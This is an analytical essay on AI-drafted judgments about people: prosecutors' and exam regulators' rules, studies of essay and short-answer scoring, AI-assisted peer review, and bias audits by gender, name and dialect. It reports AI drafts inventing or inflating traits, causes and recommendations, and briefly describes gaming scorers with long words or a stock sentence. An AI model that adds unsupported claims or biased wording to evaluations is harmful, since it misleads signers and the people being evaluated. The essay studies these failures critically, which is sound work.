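In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI. Daniel Clark, the office's chief deputy for mainstream criminal cases, wrote in a memo published by GeekWire, "All reports must be produced entirely by the authoring officer." Clark described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A busy officer could easily miss such an error and swear to the report under penalty of perjury.

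Clark's reasons were nearly all practical and included confidentiality, errors, and Axon's failure to keep drafts or track how often its software made mistakes. Clark hoped prosecutors would soon be able to rely on such reports. The refusal therefore doesn't depend on the respect argument, and better software with better records could end it. The office confirmed the ban in April 2025, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

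A complaint against a Seattle police sergeant who used ChatGPT and Grammarly on internal reports shows how hard such a ban is to define. The sergeant told the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) that the tools generally served as an editor for spelling, grammar and tone. The office found that the prosecutor's statement did not apply because this was not a criminal case. In a criminal case, the word "entirely" would seem to rule out a grammar checker, though Clark's memo acknowledged that AI is already in many everyday products.

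Writing teachers have resisted machine scoring for longer. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) reviews two decades of their criticism. Les Perelman, one of the critics, showed that students could game scoring programs with long words and connectives such as "however". Aull also held that computers cannot interpret or infer, but that objection is much weaker now that language models can follow an argument. Perelman's other objection, which has held up better, is that writing is an attempt to get something from one mind into another, so a student whose essay no person reads has missed part of the exercise. Aull asks teachers to engage with automated scoring rather than calling for a ban, and also describes human raters who undervalue essays in nonstandard English even when the content is as good.

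Ofqual has the firmest rule. In September 2023 it told exam boards that AI could not be the sole marker of students' work, partly because its regulations require human judgment in marking (Ofqual, 2024). It updated its policy in July 2026 but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In Texas, by contrast, software alone scores most written answers in the state's reading tests.

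The English rule leaves room for AI drafts. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* says an assessor has to be a person, but someone who only reviews marks counts as an assessor. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from another awarding body, lets assessors use AI if they review its output and remain accountable for the marks. Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, the working paper quoted by Wonkhe, says AI could not be the "sole or primary marker" under current rules. But Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking with the right safeguards, and leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

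### Inconsistent judges and reluctant writers

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, points out that examiners get tired, disagree and drift. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and referred doubtful cases to people. The association is right that a lone human judge is a poor standard. Exam boards have long dealt with this through double marking and moderation, and software can add another check after a person has recorded a judgment, a use Ofqual favours. Human inconsistency is a good reason to get a second judgment, but it doesn't settle whether a person or software should make the first one.

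A ban on drafting help would also most disadvantage people who have difficulty writing. A dyslexic manager may be an excellent judge of staff, but if that manager has to write every word unaided, an analyst's review could suffer because of the manager's spelling. Disabled and neurodivergent social workers have found AI transcription especially valuable for similar reasons. This is a decisive objection to requiring a person to write the whole text, but not to requiring that person to supply the judgment, which they could do by speaking.

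### Where a line could fall

Institutions often try to use the seriousness of a case to decide whether a person must write the report. By default, Axon's software excludes incidents involving felonies or arrests, but Stanley quotes company executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions". This criterion is also questionable in principle, because the police report in a minor case is often the only account apart from the defendant's, whereas a serious case is likely to have many other sources.

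A more defensible rule would specify both which statements a person must write and when. Before seeing any AI text, the signer would record any ratings, characterisations and recommendations, and what they had personally observed. Software could then transcribe and arrange this account, correct the grammar, and add checkable facts with their sources. For example, the analyst's manager might talk for two minutes about the quiet meetings and the requests for a brief, and admit to being unsure what they meant. The finished review could mention initiative only if the manager had raised it.

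Some police products come close to this. The Federation of American Scientists describes systems that interview the officer aloud and draft a report from the answers. That brings back some of the contamination problem, because a chatbot's questions can distort a witness's memory. Such a system should first ask the officer for an open-ended account, then ask for details.

Polishing also needs limits, because it can introduce new judgments. Software asked to improve "quiet in planning meetings" might return "disengaged in planning meetings". The signer would have to compare the final text with the original account, which is quick when the recording lasts two minutes.

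No institution could enforce this perfectly, since a manager could get a draft from a private chatbot and read it aloud. But a dated recording is better evidence than an assurance that nobody used AI, which is all a ban usually provides.

The rule also doesn't help when no person has observed the work. At Tailor Brands, no manager has formed a view of most of the customer-support exchanges that AI scores, so those scores should go into an employee's file attributed to the software, without a manager's signature.

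## Do AI-written judgments assess what they claim to assess?

Who drafts a judgment matters less if the software judges well. Ratings are the easiest judgments to check, because researchers have thousands of school essays and short answers that people have already scored. Comments are harder to check, and much of the best evidence about them comes from reviews of scientific papers rather than of people.

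### A chatbot with a marking scheme

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher et al., 2026) tested six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, with no special training for the task. The researchers gave each model the question, the scoring guide and the essay, and asked for a score with a short explanation, much as a teacher might paste an essay and a marking scheme into a chatbot. On 3,352 essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10, agreement (kappa) between a model and a human rater was never higher than 0.30, compared with 0.72 between two human raters.

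The models tended to score toward the middle of the scale, rating weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower. Among the essays with the largest disagreements, the researchers found that models often gave short, underdeveloped essays credit for addressing the question. The models also marked down well-developed essays for small spelling or punctuation errors that the human raters had let pass. Every essay with a top human score contained at least one error that a language checker could find. The models' higher scores were limited to weak essays, and on one of the two essay sets most models scored below the human raters overall.

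The kappa figures understate how well the models told good essays from bad. Llama 3's scores on one set had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.30, so it ranked the essays moderately well but used the scale differently from the human markers. An exam board could correct much of that difference by rescaling the scores against a few hundred human-marked essays, but a teacher using a chatbot to mark thirty essays has no human-marked set to rescale against.

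The models' explanations matched their scores, with more criticism for low scores and more praise for high ones. Mathew and colleagues treat this consistency as a strength. But it could mislead a signer, because a comment that fits its rating seems to confirm the rating, even though the same model produced both in the same answer.

Other researchers have had better results. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that most agreement figures fell between 0.30 and 0.80. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions. In one study, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the prompt included sample essays at different score levels. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and 55 of the 65 concerned writing in language classes. Only seven concerned essays testing subject knowledge, which is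 closer to judging what someone has done at work.

### Easy for people, hard for the model

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found no sign that the questions that are harder for people to score are also harder for software to score. The paper combines 890 results from eight studies, all using the same ten questions, five on science and five on reading, that schoolchildren had answered in a few sentences. How well human raters agreed on a question did not predict how well a model would agree with them. These results do not support sending the cases people find difficult to a human and trusting the software with the rest.

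The clearest example is a question that asked pupils to name one trait of a story character called Rose and support it with a detail. Human raters found this the easiest of the ten questions to score, with a kappa of 0.97 between them, but GPT-4's kappa was only 0.50. Some pupils had written that Rose was "frustrated" or was "caring for her sister". Human raters recognised these as a passing emotion and an action, not traits, but the models often gave credit for them. Hardy gave the models fuller instructions and the whole story, and asked them to reason first, but reports informally that little changed. In a similar mistake, the draft about the analyst presented two requests for a written brief as a trait, lack of initiative.

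Hardy also compared encoder models with decoder models. Encoders, such as BERT, read a whole passage in both directions at once, while decoders, such as GPT, produce text one piece at a time. Agreement was 0.37 lower for the decoders, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.58. Hardy warns readers to rely only on the direction of this result, not its size. Even the direction should be treated with caution, because researchers had trained all of the encoders on human-scored answers to the same questions but had given most of the decoders only a prompt. Hardy's analysis allows for differences in training, but the effects of training and model type are hard to separate when the two overlap so much.

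The newest model in Hardy's data was GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, so the 0.37 gap is weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. Hardy found that larger models did somewhat better, which is a reason to expect progress, but Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from one generation to the next. The lack of any link between how difficult a case is for people and how difficult it is for a model is likely to last longer than the gap. An institution can easily check for it by having people score a sample of cases that look simple as well as cases that look hard.

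Published figures may also overstate how well the software performs. Hardy found 75 studies that tested a language model on these ten questions, and 65 of them either did not report the standard measure of agreement or left some questions out. Hardy concludes that researchers were hiding poor results. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a buyer should still ask a vendor for results on every question it tested.

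### Systems trained for one question

The scoring engine in Texas is a different kind of tool from a chatbot. For each test question, its developer trains a separate model on answers that people have scored, then trains it again on answers from the current test. The engine also estimates how likely each score is to match a human's, and sends the least certain tenth to human raters.

| What was scored | Scoring system | Kappa, system and humans | Kappa, two humans |
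|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, Mathew and colleagues | Six general models with a prompt | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.72 |
| The question about Rose, Hardy | GPT-4 with a prompt | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Short answers in Texas, random sample | Engine trained for each question | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Short answers in Texas, low confidence | Engine trained for each question | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The Texas Education Agency's random sample is good evidence that software can match trained raters, but not that it beats them. The engine's 0.86 is higher than the raters' 0.82, but the engine had a more reliable standard to match. The agency compared the engine with the final human score, which an expert had settled whenever two raters disagreed, but compared the raters only with each other.

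Human raters also agreed less on the answers the engine scored with low confidence, but the engine's agreement fell further. On the tenth-grade essays, its kappa for grammar and spelling dropped from 0.82 in the random sample to 0.38 in the low-confidence answers. The engine could identify many of the answers it was likely to get wrong, which is more useful to an institution than slightly higher average agreement. A drafting tool for staff reviews would need a similar signal for each characterisation, validated against real human judgments.

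The agency used roughly 2,500 to 23,000 human-scored answers to retrain and check the engine on each question. Few employers could copy this part of the method, because they don't have thousands of analysts writing reports on the same assignment.

### When both raters reward the wrong thing

Even excellent agreement between a person and a machine wouldn't show that their judgments assess what they claim to assess, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose two raters both judge essays mainly by length. If length has a correlation of 0.85 with each rater's scores, and everything else in the scores is random, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The two human raters of the school essays in Mathew and colleagues' study had the same correlation. They surely considered more than length, but the correlation alone can't prove it.

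The raters' scores rose sharply with length. This may be fair, since a pupil needs space to develop an argument, but the raters may also have rewarded length itself. If they did, some of the models' disagreement with them counts in the models' favor. Nobody can tell from the scores which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies when a manager prefers long self-assessments.

Scoring guides can cause the same problem. Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, reviewed 46 studies in which language models scored argumentative essays. Most of the 82 qualities scored in those studies concerned style and language, and very few concerned whether the reasoning was sound or whether the writer had dealt with opposing views. A model's scores on such a guide could match human raters' scores perfectly and still show almost nothing about how well a student argues.

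A better test is to alter the input, as Debelak and Ziegler did with stray letters. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* with a system that scores skills such as teamwork and communication, which are much closer to what a staff review covers than essay writing is. Students read about a situation, such as two friends who clash while leading a group project, and write a few sentences about how to handle it. GPT-5-series models pick out relevant features of each answer, and a simpler statistical model turns those into a score from 1 to 5. The developers had trained the system on 26,571 human-rated answers, and it performed about as well as the human raters.

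The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again. The average score for the originals was 3.11.

| Change to the answer | New average score |
|---|---|
| Pasted in a second copy of the answer | 2.82 |
| Restated the situation, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Altered 30% of the characters at random | 2.98 |
| Added a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
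| Matched the answer to a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched the answer to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

These results are mostly encouraging. Padding didn't help, and students lost very little for spelling so bad that a person would struggle to read it. Simplifying or complicating the vocabulary and sentences had little effect. Older systems did worse on some of these tests. Walsh and Ivan cite work by Ravindran and Choi in which adding a second copy of an essay raised an earlier type of model's score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. A 2018 study by Choi and Cho found that spelling errors had a large effect on trained human raters' scores. Software could therefore be fairer than a manager who takes spelling mistakes as a sign of poor thinking.

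The stock sentence raised the average by only 0.17 points, but it is a small cause for concern because anyone could memorise it and the researchers tried just one. Answers to the wrong question about the same skill also kept a fair amount of credit, perhaps because they contained the right kind of remarks about collaboration. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test, and the one system they examined was designed to ignore writing quality, unlike a general chatbot with a short prompt.

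The test also measures what students say they would do. A student can write a thoughtful answer about resolving a conflict and then behave badly in a real one. An employer faces the same problem when AI drafts a review from an employee's self-assessment, because even a system that reads the text perfectly has only the employee's account of the work.

### What reviews of scientific papers show

At the large machine-learning conferences, several reviewers write a review of each submitted paper and rate it, and a senior reviewer then recommends whether to accept it. Many reviewers now use AI, and the conferences publish many of the reviews, so peer review is one of the few places where outsiders can study AI-assisted judgments in bulk. The reviews concern papers, so they can only suggest what might happen when AI is used to evaluate people.

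Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which reviews contained substantial AI text. At one of the conferences, ICLR, almost 11,000 papers had at least one review with signs of AI help and one without. Scores for the same paper were about a quarter of a point higher, on a ten-point scale, in the AI-assisted reviews.

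The higher scores went mostly to weak papers. When another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews, but the difference disappeared for good papers. This explained why AI-assisted reviews had at first seemed to favor papers written with AI, because those papers were more common among the weak ones. AI-assisted reviews matched the final decision 74% of the time, compared with 78% for other reviews. But that comparison favors the other reviews, because they made up most of the evidence behind the decisions.

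Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may be busier, less expert or kinder. To see what the software does alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write complete reviews. It rated nearly every paper 6 or 7, regardless of quality. Ratings from reviewers who used AI differed much more between good and bad papers. These reviewers may have lowered the software's ratings, or formed their own view first and used AI only to write it up. It is impossible to tell which from the published text, though knowing would help an employer decide how its managers should use such tools.

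However, a model's leniency can change with the task. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a paper's existing reviews and asked for a final recommendation, it became too strict, recommending that 19% of papers be accepted when the conference had accepted 47%. An employer that tests a tool for drafting reviews can't assume it will be equally lenient or strict when summarising several colleagues' feedback.

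Newer models have given mixed results. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude assess 60 papers. Their ratings averaged 7.3 and 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 papers and found that the OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers and ordinary acceptances much as humans did. But human ratings separated the ordinary acceptances from the few papers that earned a talk, and none of the three models' ratings did. It also found that models and human reviewers could give similar ratings but disagree about which weaknesses mattered most. A manager who checks only that a draft's rating looks right could therefore sign off on reasons they don't share.

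AI reviewers in the Baumann experiment agreed with each other (correlation 0.49) far more than with people (0.15). So if two managers use similar software and both drafts call an employee a strong communicator, the second draft adds less evidence than an independent second opinion would.

An AI system also rewrote the papers after seeing the first AI review, with no new research. The AI reviewers then rated the papers 0.45 points higher on average. An employee who has AI polish a self-assessment might likewise get a more favorable evaluation from a manager's drafting tool, though this experiment did not test evaluations of staff.

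If a drafting tool compresses ratings so that almost everyone gets a 3 out of 5, later readers of a personnel file can't use the rating to tell people apart and have to rely on the comments. The quality of the tool's prose then matters more.

### Praise nobody asked for

The wording of AI-written reviews can also be biased. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI reviews, counted reviews of ICLR papers that contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". These appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 by people. The prompt did not ask whether to accept the paper, but Llama usually added a recommendation anyway. If a model did the same in a staff review, it could put a recommendation for promotion on file that the manager never considered.

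Generic wording is another weakness. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers included the same stock question about how a method would handle something, while the most common phrases in human reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. A remark that fits almost any paper gives the reader no information about the one under review, and because it is seldom wrong, counting errors won't catch it. In a staff review, "would benefit from greater visibility" is similarly generic.

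Hardy also ran an experiment much closer to a record about a person. In July 2024, Hardy typed brief notes about imaginary pupils into a Khan Academy tool that drafts individualized education programs, the legally binding plans for American children in special education. The notes described a child in a third-grade math class who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports", and included the child's race or ethnicity. All 69 distinct plans included a system for reinforcing good behavior, although the notes didn't mention any bad behavior. About 70% included staff training, which doesn't belong in a child's plan.

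Hardy could also get a different plan just by adding blank spaces to the notes. A teacher who generated only one plan could not have known that extra spaces could change its contents. The tool may have changed in the more than two years since then, and Hardy chose poor notes on purpose. But teachers with thirty plans or reports to write do produce notes like these, which is one reason they want drafting software.

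### Three notes and a paragraph

A small invented example shows how this happens sentence by sentence. A science teacher has three notes on a pupil called Maya: "9 of 10 homeworks on time", "works well with lab partner" and "test marks down since January". The teacher asks a chatbot for a report comment and gets this:

"Maya is a conscientious student who hands in her homework on time. She is a natural team player and works well with her lab partner. Her test marks have fallen since January as she has lost confidence, and she should revise more thoroughly."

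| Claim in the draft | Basis in the notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hands in her homework on time | Nine times out of ten | Supported |
| Is conscientious | Only the homework | Inflated |
| Works well with her lab partner | Stated | Supported |
| Is a natural team player | One partner in one subject | Inflated |
| Her test marks have fallen since January | Stated | Supported |
| She has lost confidence | None | Invented |
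| She should revise more thoroughly | None | Invented |

Only three of the seven claims are properly supported, and those three just repeat the notes. The other four are two traits, a cause and a piece of advice. The chatbot added these because a fluent comment usually has all of them and the notes had none.

If the invented claim that Maya has lost confidence is false, the school might help her with her confidence when she needs glasses, or when the tests became harder for everyone in January. The advice to revise more thoroughly could also be unfair, because it implies that she hasn't been working hard enough.

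The inflated claims are harder to notice because each one is based on a true note. A system that linked every sentence to its evidence would show a link for "natural team player", and a teacher in a hurry might see the link and not check the note. The claims are also flattering, so neither Maya nor her parents are likely to complain. The harm would come later, for instance if a teacher choosing between two pupils for a team project compared this comment with a more careful one about the other pupil.

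The teacher could instead tell the software not to add traits, causes or advice. The comment would then say that Maya handed in nine of her ten homeworks on time, works well with her lab partner and has had lower test marks since January. If that seems too little for a school report, the teacher needs to add more observations, because the software has no information about Maya except what the teacher provides.

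## Are AI-drafted evaluations fair to different groups?

Maya's teacher also told the chatbot Maya's name. A name can suggest a pupil's sex and ethnic background, and it may affect the draft even though nobody asked the system to consider it. A dialect in a transcript, or a note in a school file that a child has a learning disability, may also affect the draft. Good overall agreement with human raters doesn't rule out bias, because the system may still make most of its errors on one group.

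### Three kinds of difference

People use the word "bias" for three different findings. Software may give one group lower scores on average, make larger errors about one group when both performed equally well, or describe equal performance in different words, such as calling a man "disabled" and a woman with the same condition "independent". An average gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the groups may have performed differently. Unequal errors and unequal wording do show bias, because the software is treating equal performance differently.

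For example, trained raters scored a public set of 12,100 essays written in 2006 and 2007 for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. They put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the top band, but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. That gap isn't evidence that the raters were unfair if the German speakers wrote better English. Equal averages wouldn't have proved the raters fair either, because they could have produced that result by marking the stronger group down.

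Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, ran these essays through a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 other essays. The model's agreement with the bands assigned by human raters, measured by kappa, was 0.702, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. But within every band, the model scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian languages.

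This looks like unequal error, though the bands are too wide to be sure. The middle band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data don't include exact human scores. German speakers did better overall, so their middle-band essays may have been closer to 3.5, and some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

### Harsh on grammar

Huang and Wilson (2025) found that both traditional scoring software and language models gave English learners different scores than human raters did, so an institution can't avoid the problem just by choosing the older software.

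Grammar may be part of the explanation. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested open-weight models on three sets of essays, one of them written entirely by English learners. On that set, their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about one point lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. The human raters seem to have forgiven mistakes as long as the meaning was clear.

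These figures compare a model with people and don't measure differences between groups. But a tool that penalises grammatical mistakes this heavily will probably do the most harm to people who make them most often, including many who write in a second language. If the job is analysing data, the tool is also measuring the wrong construct.

Kucia and colleagues recommend having people score a small sample, working out how far the model is off on each trait, and correcting for it. Five essays were usually enough to detect a bias in the English learners' set, but some combinations of model and trait in the other sets needed hundreds, and one needed 1,460. Measuring a bias well enough to correct it is also harder than detecting it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that a correction based on 30 to 100 human-rated essays removed most of the error that such a correction can remove.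 It did not remove a model's disagreements with people about particular essays.

Applying the same correction to everyone can't close a gap between groups, as the earlier example of second-language writers showed. An employer could estimate a separate correction for each group, but then it would be adding points to someone's rating because of their first language. The employer would do better to find the trait that causes the gap and stop scoring that trait in jobs that don't require it. None of this helps with written comments, which can't be corrected by adding or subtracting points.

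### The same notes about a man and a woman

Researchers test for biased wording by changing one detail in the input and comparing the results. The best-known early example, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), found that AI-written reference letters showed the gender bias its title describes. A later review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, describes a similar study in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in men's letters and more communal language in women's. Newer models have since replaced those and behave less predictably.

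Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs from real records in a London borough. Rickman made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed, then had several models summarise both. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the summaries of men and women. Google's Gemma did, as in the pairs below.

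| Notes about a man | The same notes about a woman |
|---|---|
| Has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | Is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| Had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| Is "unable to access the community" | Is "able to manage her daily activities" |

Gemma's summaries used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented mentions across all the models tested, so the women's summaries differed from the men's mostly by leaving conditions out. A social worker who checked a woman's summary for false statements would find few, but a manager who used it to allocate care might still think the woman needed less help. Rickman didn't test whether the wording changed anyone's care.

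Google pointed out that Gemma had since reached its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. That is a fair reply about Gemma, but a social worker may not know which model their transcription product uses.

Explicit labels can have stronger effects than names. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders, then repeated this with the same essays and an added sentence about the student. When the sentence said that the student was an English learner, the feedback contained more about spelling and verb tenses and less about evidence and argument. When it said that the student had a learning disability, the feedback was simpler and more encouraging, with less substantive criticism.

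A teacher may want some of this, since a child with a learning disability may need simpler explanations. But the models adjusted their feedback to the label, not to anything the child had written. When Tan and colleagues used only names that suggested race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A school could therefore prevent much of the problem by keeping such labels out of the drafting software unless a particular comment needs them. This is harder once a vendor connects the software to the pupil's whole file.

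### Names improve, dialects don't

Companies have had years to fix the bias that names cause in hiring, and the bias toward white applicants found in a 2023 model has not persisted in later ones, though some favor other groups instead, which isn't fair either. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended an interview 2.1 percentage points more often when the name suggested a white applicant. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models tested also favored women.

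A model that favours a group on hiring can still rate it lower on character. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short biographies. All 19 called people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with white names, but 18 called them self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6 percentage points. The second result is more relevant to permanent records, because "lacks self-discipline" is the kind of characterisation that goes into a personnel file and stays there.

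In a separate experiment, Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

| Quality | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version |
|---|---|
| Has a professional tone | −77 percentage points |
| Is hireable | −31 |
| Is intelligent | −18 |
| Is self-disciplined | −15 |

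Every model marked the dialect down for professional tone and hireability. "Professional tone" usually means standard English, which could explain the lower tone scores but not why the same message in dialect made its writer seem less intelligent or less disciplined. The texts were short and few, and Törnberg put the dialect features in systematically, so real writing might produce smaller gaps.

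*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found dialect bias, which grew when the prompt named the dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models attached more negative adjectives to Nigerian Pidgin than to the same content in standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which carries prestige in Nigeria, did better in some contexts, so the models seem to respond partly to a dialect's status, not only to the speaker's identity.

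The effect of clues to a person's background on AI-drafted evaluations matters more as software drafts more records from recordings. A manager's notes might contain little beyond an employee's name that suggests their background, but a transcript of a care visit or a police stop can contain pages of a person's own speech.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors could easily see. Comparing the scores for "Emily" and "Lakisha" takes less work than testing for dialect bias. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found a similar pattern in essay feedback from models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stating the student's gender had only a minor effect, but implicit cues to gender changed the feedback.

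### The person asking and the words on the form

The manager's writing style can affect the draft too. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. The first used more of the features linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "I think" and "we", while the second was more direct. Four older models, including GPT-4, tended to answer requests in the first style in plainer, less formal language. Adding a man's or woman's name to the request made no such difference.

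None of those documents was a performance review. But if the effect carries over, two equally good analysts could get different reviews because one has a manager who writes "I think she maybe handled the client well". The analysts' own sex or background would not cause the difference, so an audit that looked only at the people under review would miss it.

The wording of a form can also affect groups differently. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women recommendation scores 0.82 points lower, on a ten-point scale, when a job posting used assertive, competitive language instead of communal language, while men's scores didn't change. An employer whose review template asks whether people "drive results" should test that template rather than rely on a vendor's results with a neutral one.

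Telling the software to be fair does not reliably remove bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, cites evidence that such instructions often reduce bias only superficially and fail in realistic conditions.

### Compared with people

People working without AI are biased too. In the largest recent field experiment on American hiring, which Gao and colleagues used as their model, employers contacted applicants with white names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names and equivalent résumés. Tan and colleagues summarise research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, give minority students too much praise and too little useful criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which written feedback on medical students mentioned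 family and children more often when the student was a woman.

AI seems to reduce some of these biases and copy others. In the hiring test, 12 of the 13 later models had a racial gap no larger than the employers' 1.6 points, although answering yes or no to a prompt is very different from real recruitment. In school feedback, the models reproduced the teachers' pattern of more praise and less criticism. Performance reviews and care records still lack the necessary comparison, in which people write about the same cases with and without AI and researchers compare the results by group.

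AI can also make bias uniform. Suppose half of a company's managers rate women 0.2 points too low and the rest rate them fairly, so the average bias is 0.1 points. The company then adopts a tool that rates every woman 0.1 points too low, and the managers accept its ratings. The average bias hasn't changed, but a woman can no longer escape it by moving to a fairer manager. If she moves, the new manager's rating will seem to confirm the old one.

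One advantage of uniform bias is that a vendor can correct it for everyone at once, though only after someone has found it. Retraining hundreds of managers is much slower and may not work.

### Why one file is not enough

The signer is badly placed to notice a difference in how a model describes men and women. Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times in Rickman's 3,702 summaries of men and 105 times in the 3,702 matching summaries of women, or about 4.5 and 2.8 times per hundred summaries. A social worker who signed summaries for 25 men and 25 women would expect to see the word about once for the men and once or not at all for the women, which is too few times for even a careful reader to see a pattern.

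An auditor comparing that one word in ordinary records would need roughly 2,000 summaries each of men and women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the explanation might be that the men really had more complex conditions. Even with identical essays, Tan and colleagues needed about 300 before the lists of distinctive words stabilized. Asking the software why it chose a word won't help much either, since Törnberg notes that models' justifications rarely mention such influences.

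A swap test avoids the problem of real differences between groups. The tester takes a few hundred genuine sets of notes, changes one detail in each and drafts from both versions. The tester has to leave out notes whose meaning the swap would change. Rickman excluded those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of hospital triage, changed gender and name separately to show which mattered. It also measured how much the output varied when the notes stayed the same. Without that baseline, an auditor could mistake random variation for bias.

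The auditor also has to check the measuring tools. Rickman considered three programs that rate how positive a text is and rejected one because it scored otherwise identical notes about men and women differently. The other two barely agreed with each other (correlation 0.09). Counting words and reading pairs of summaries showed much more clearly what Gemma was doing.

Testing only one outcome can miss bias in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the software rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for them. An audit of AI-drafted reviews should therefore check the ratings, how the reviews describe people, what they recommend and what they leave out. It should also vary dialect as well as names. New York City already requires bias audits of automated employment decision tools, but software that only drafts comments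 may not fall under that requirement.

Where people have rated the same work, the auditor can also compare the AI's errors by group, as testing organisations do. Nesbitt and Quesen's *Machines Imitating Humans* advises testing programs to include extra cases from small groups and to publish all the results. Any bias in the human ratings would also bias this comparison.

The vendor can run swap tests before anyone uses the product, but only the institution can check what its staff finally signed. For that check, it needs to know which groups people belong to, and it needs the original drafts to see whether editing narrowed or widened the gap between groups. Many institutions would rather not hold data on group membership. They could keep it apart from the files and give only the auditor access, so the drafting software never receives it.

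## Does the standard stay the same when the AI model changes?

A bias audit describes the software as tested, so it may no longer apply once the vendor changes the model. People's standards can change too, and testing organisations have long experience of detecting this. Their methods carry over to software fairly well.

### How testing programmes keep raters steady

An examiner's standard can drift during a single exam. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* compared the scores that examiners in practical medical exams gave to the same filmed performances. The same film scored about 6% lower when it came late in the sequence than when it came early, so the examiners' standard must have changed.

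Programmes check for drift between years with trend scoring, in which current raters rescore a sample of old papers. Because the papers are the same, lower marks from this year's raters than from last year's mean the standard has changed. NAEP, the American national assessment of schoolchildren, uses this method. *t statistics*, a technical page last updated in 2009 by NCES, the agency that runs NAEP, describes software that divided the average difference between the two sets of scores by its standard error. If the result was below −1.5 or above 1.5, raters stopped scoring until a trainer and a supervisor had agreed on a remedy. In large samples, that limit also flagged about 15% of comparisons in which the standard hadn't changed.

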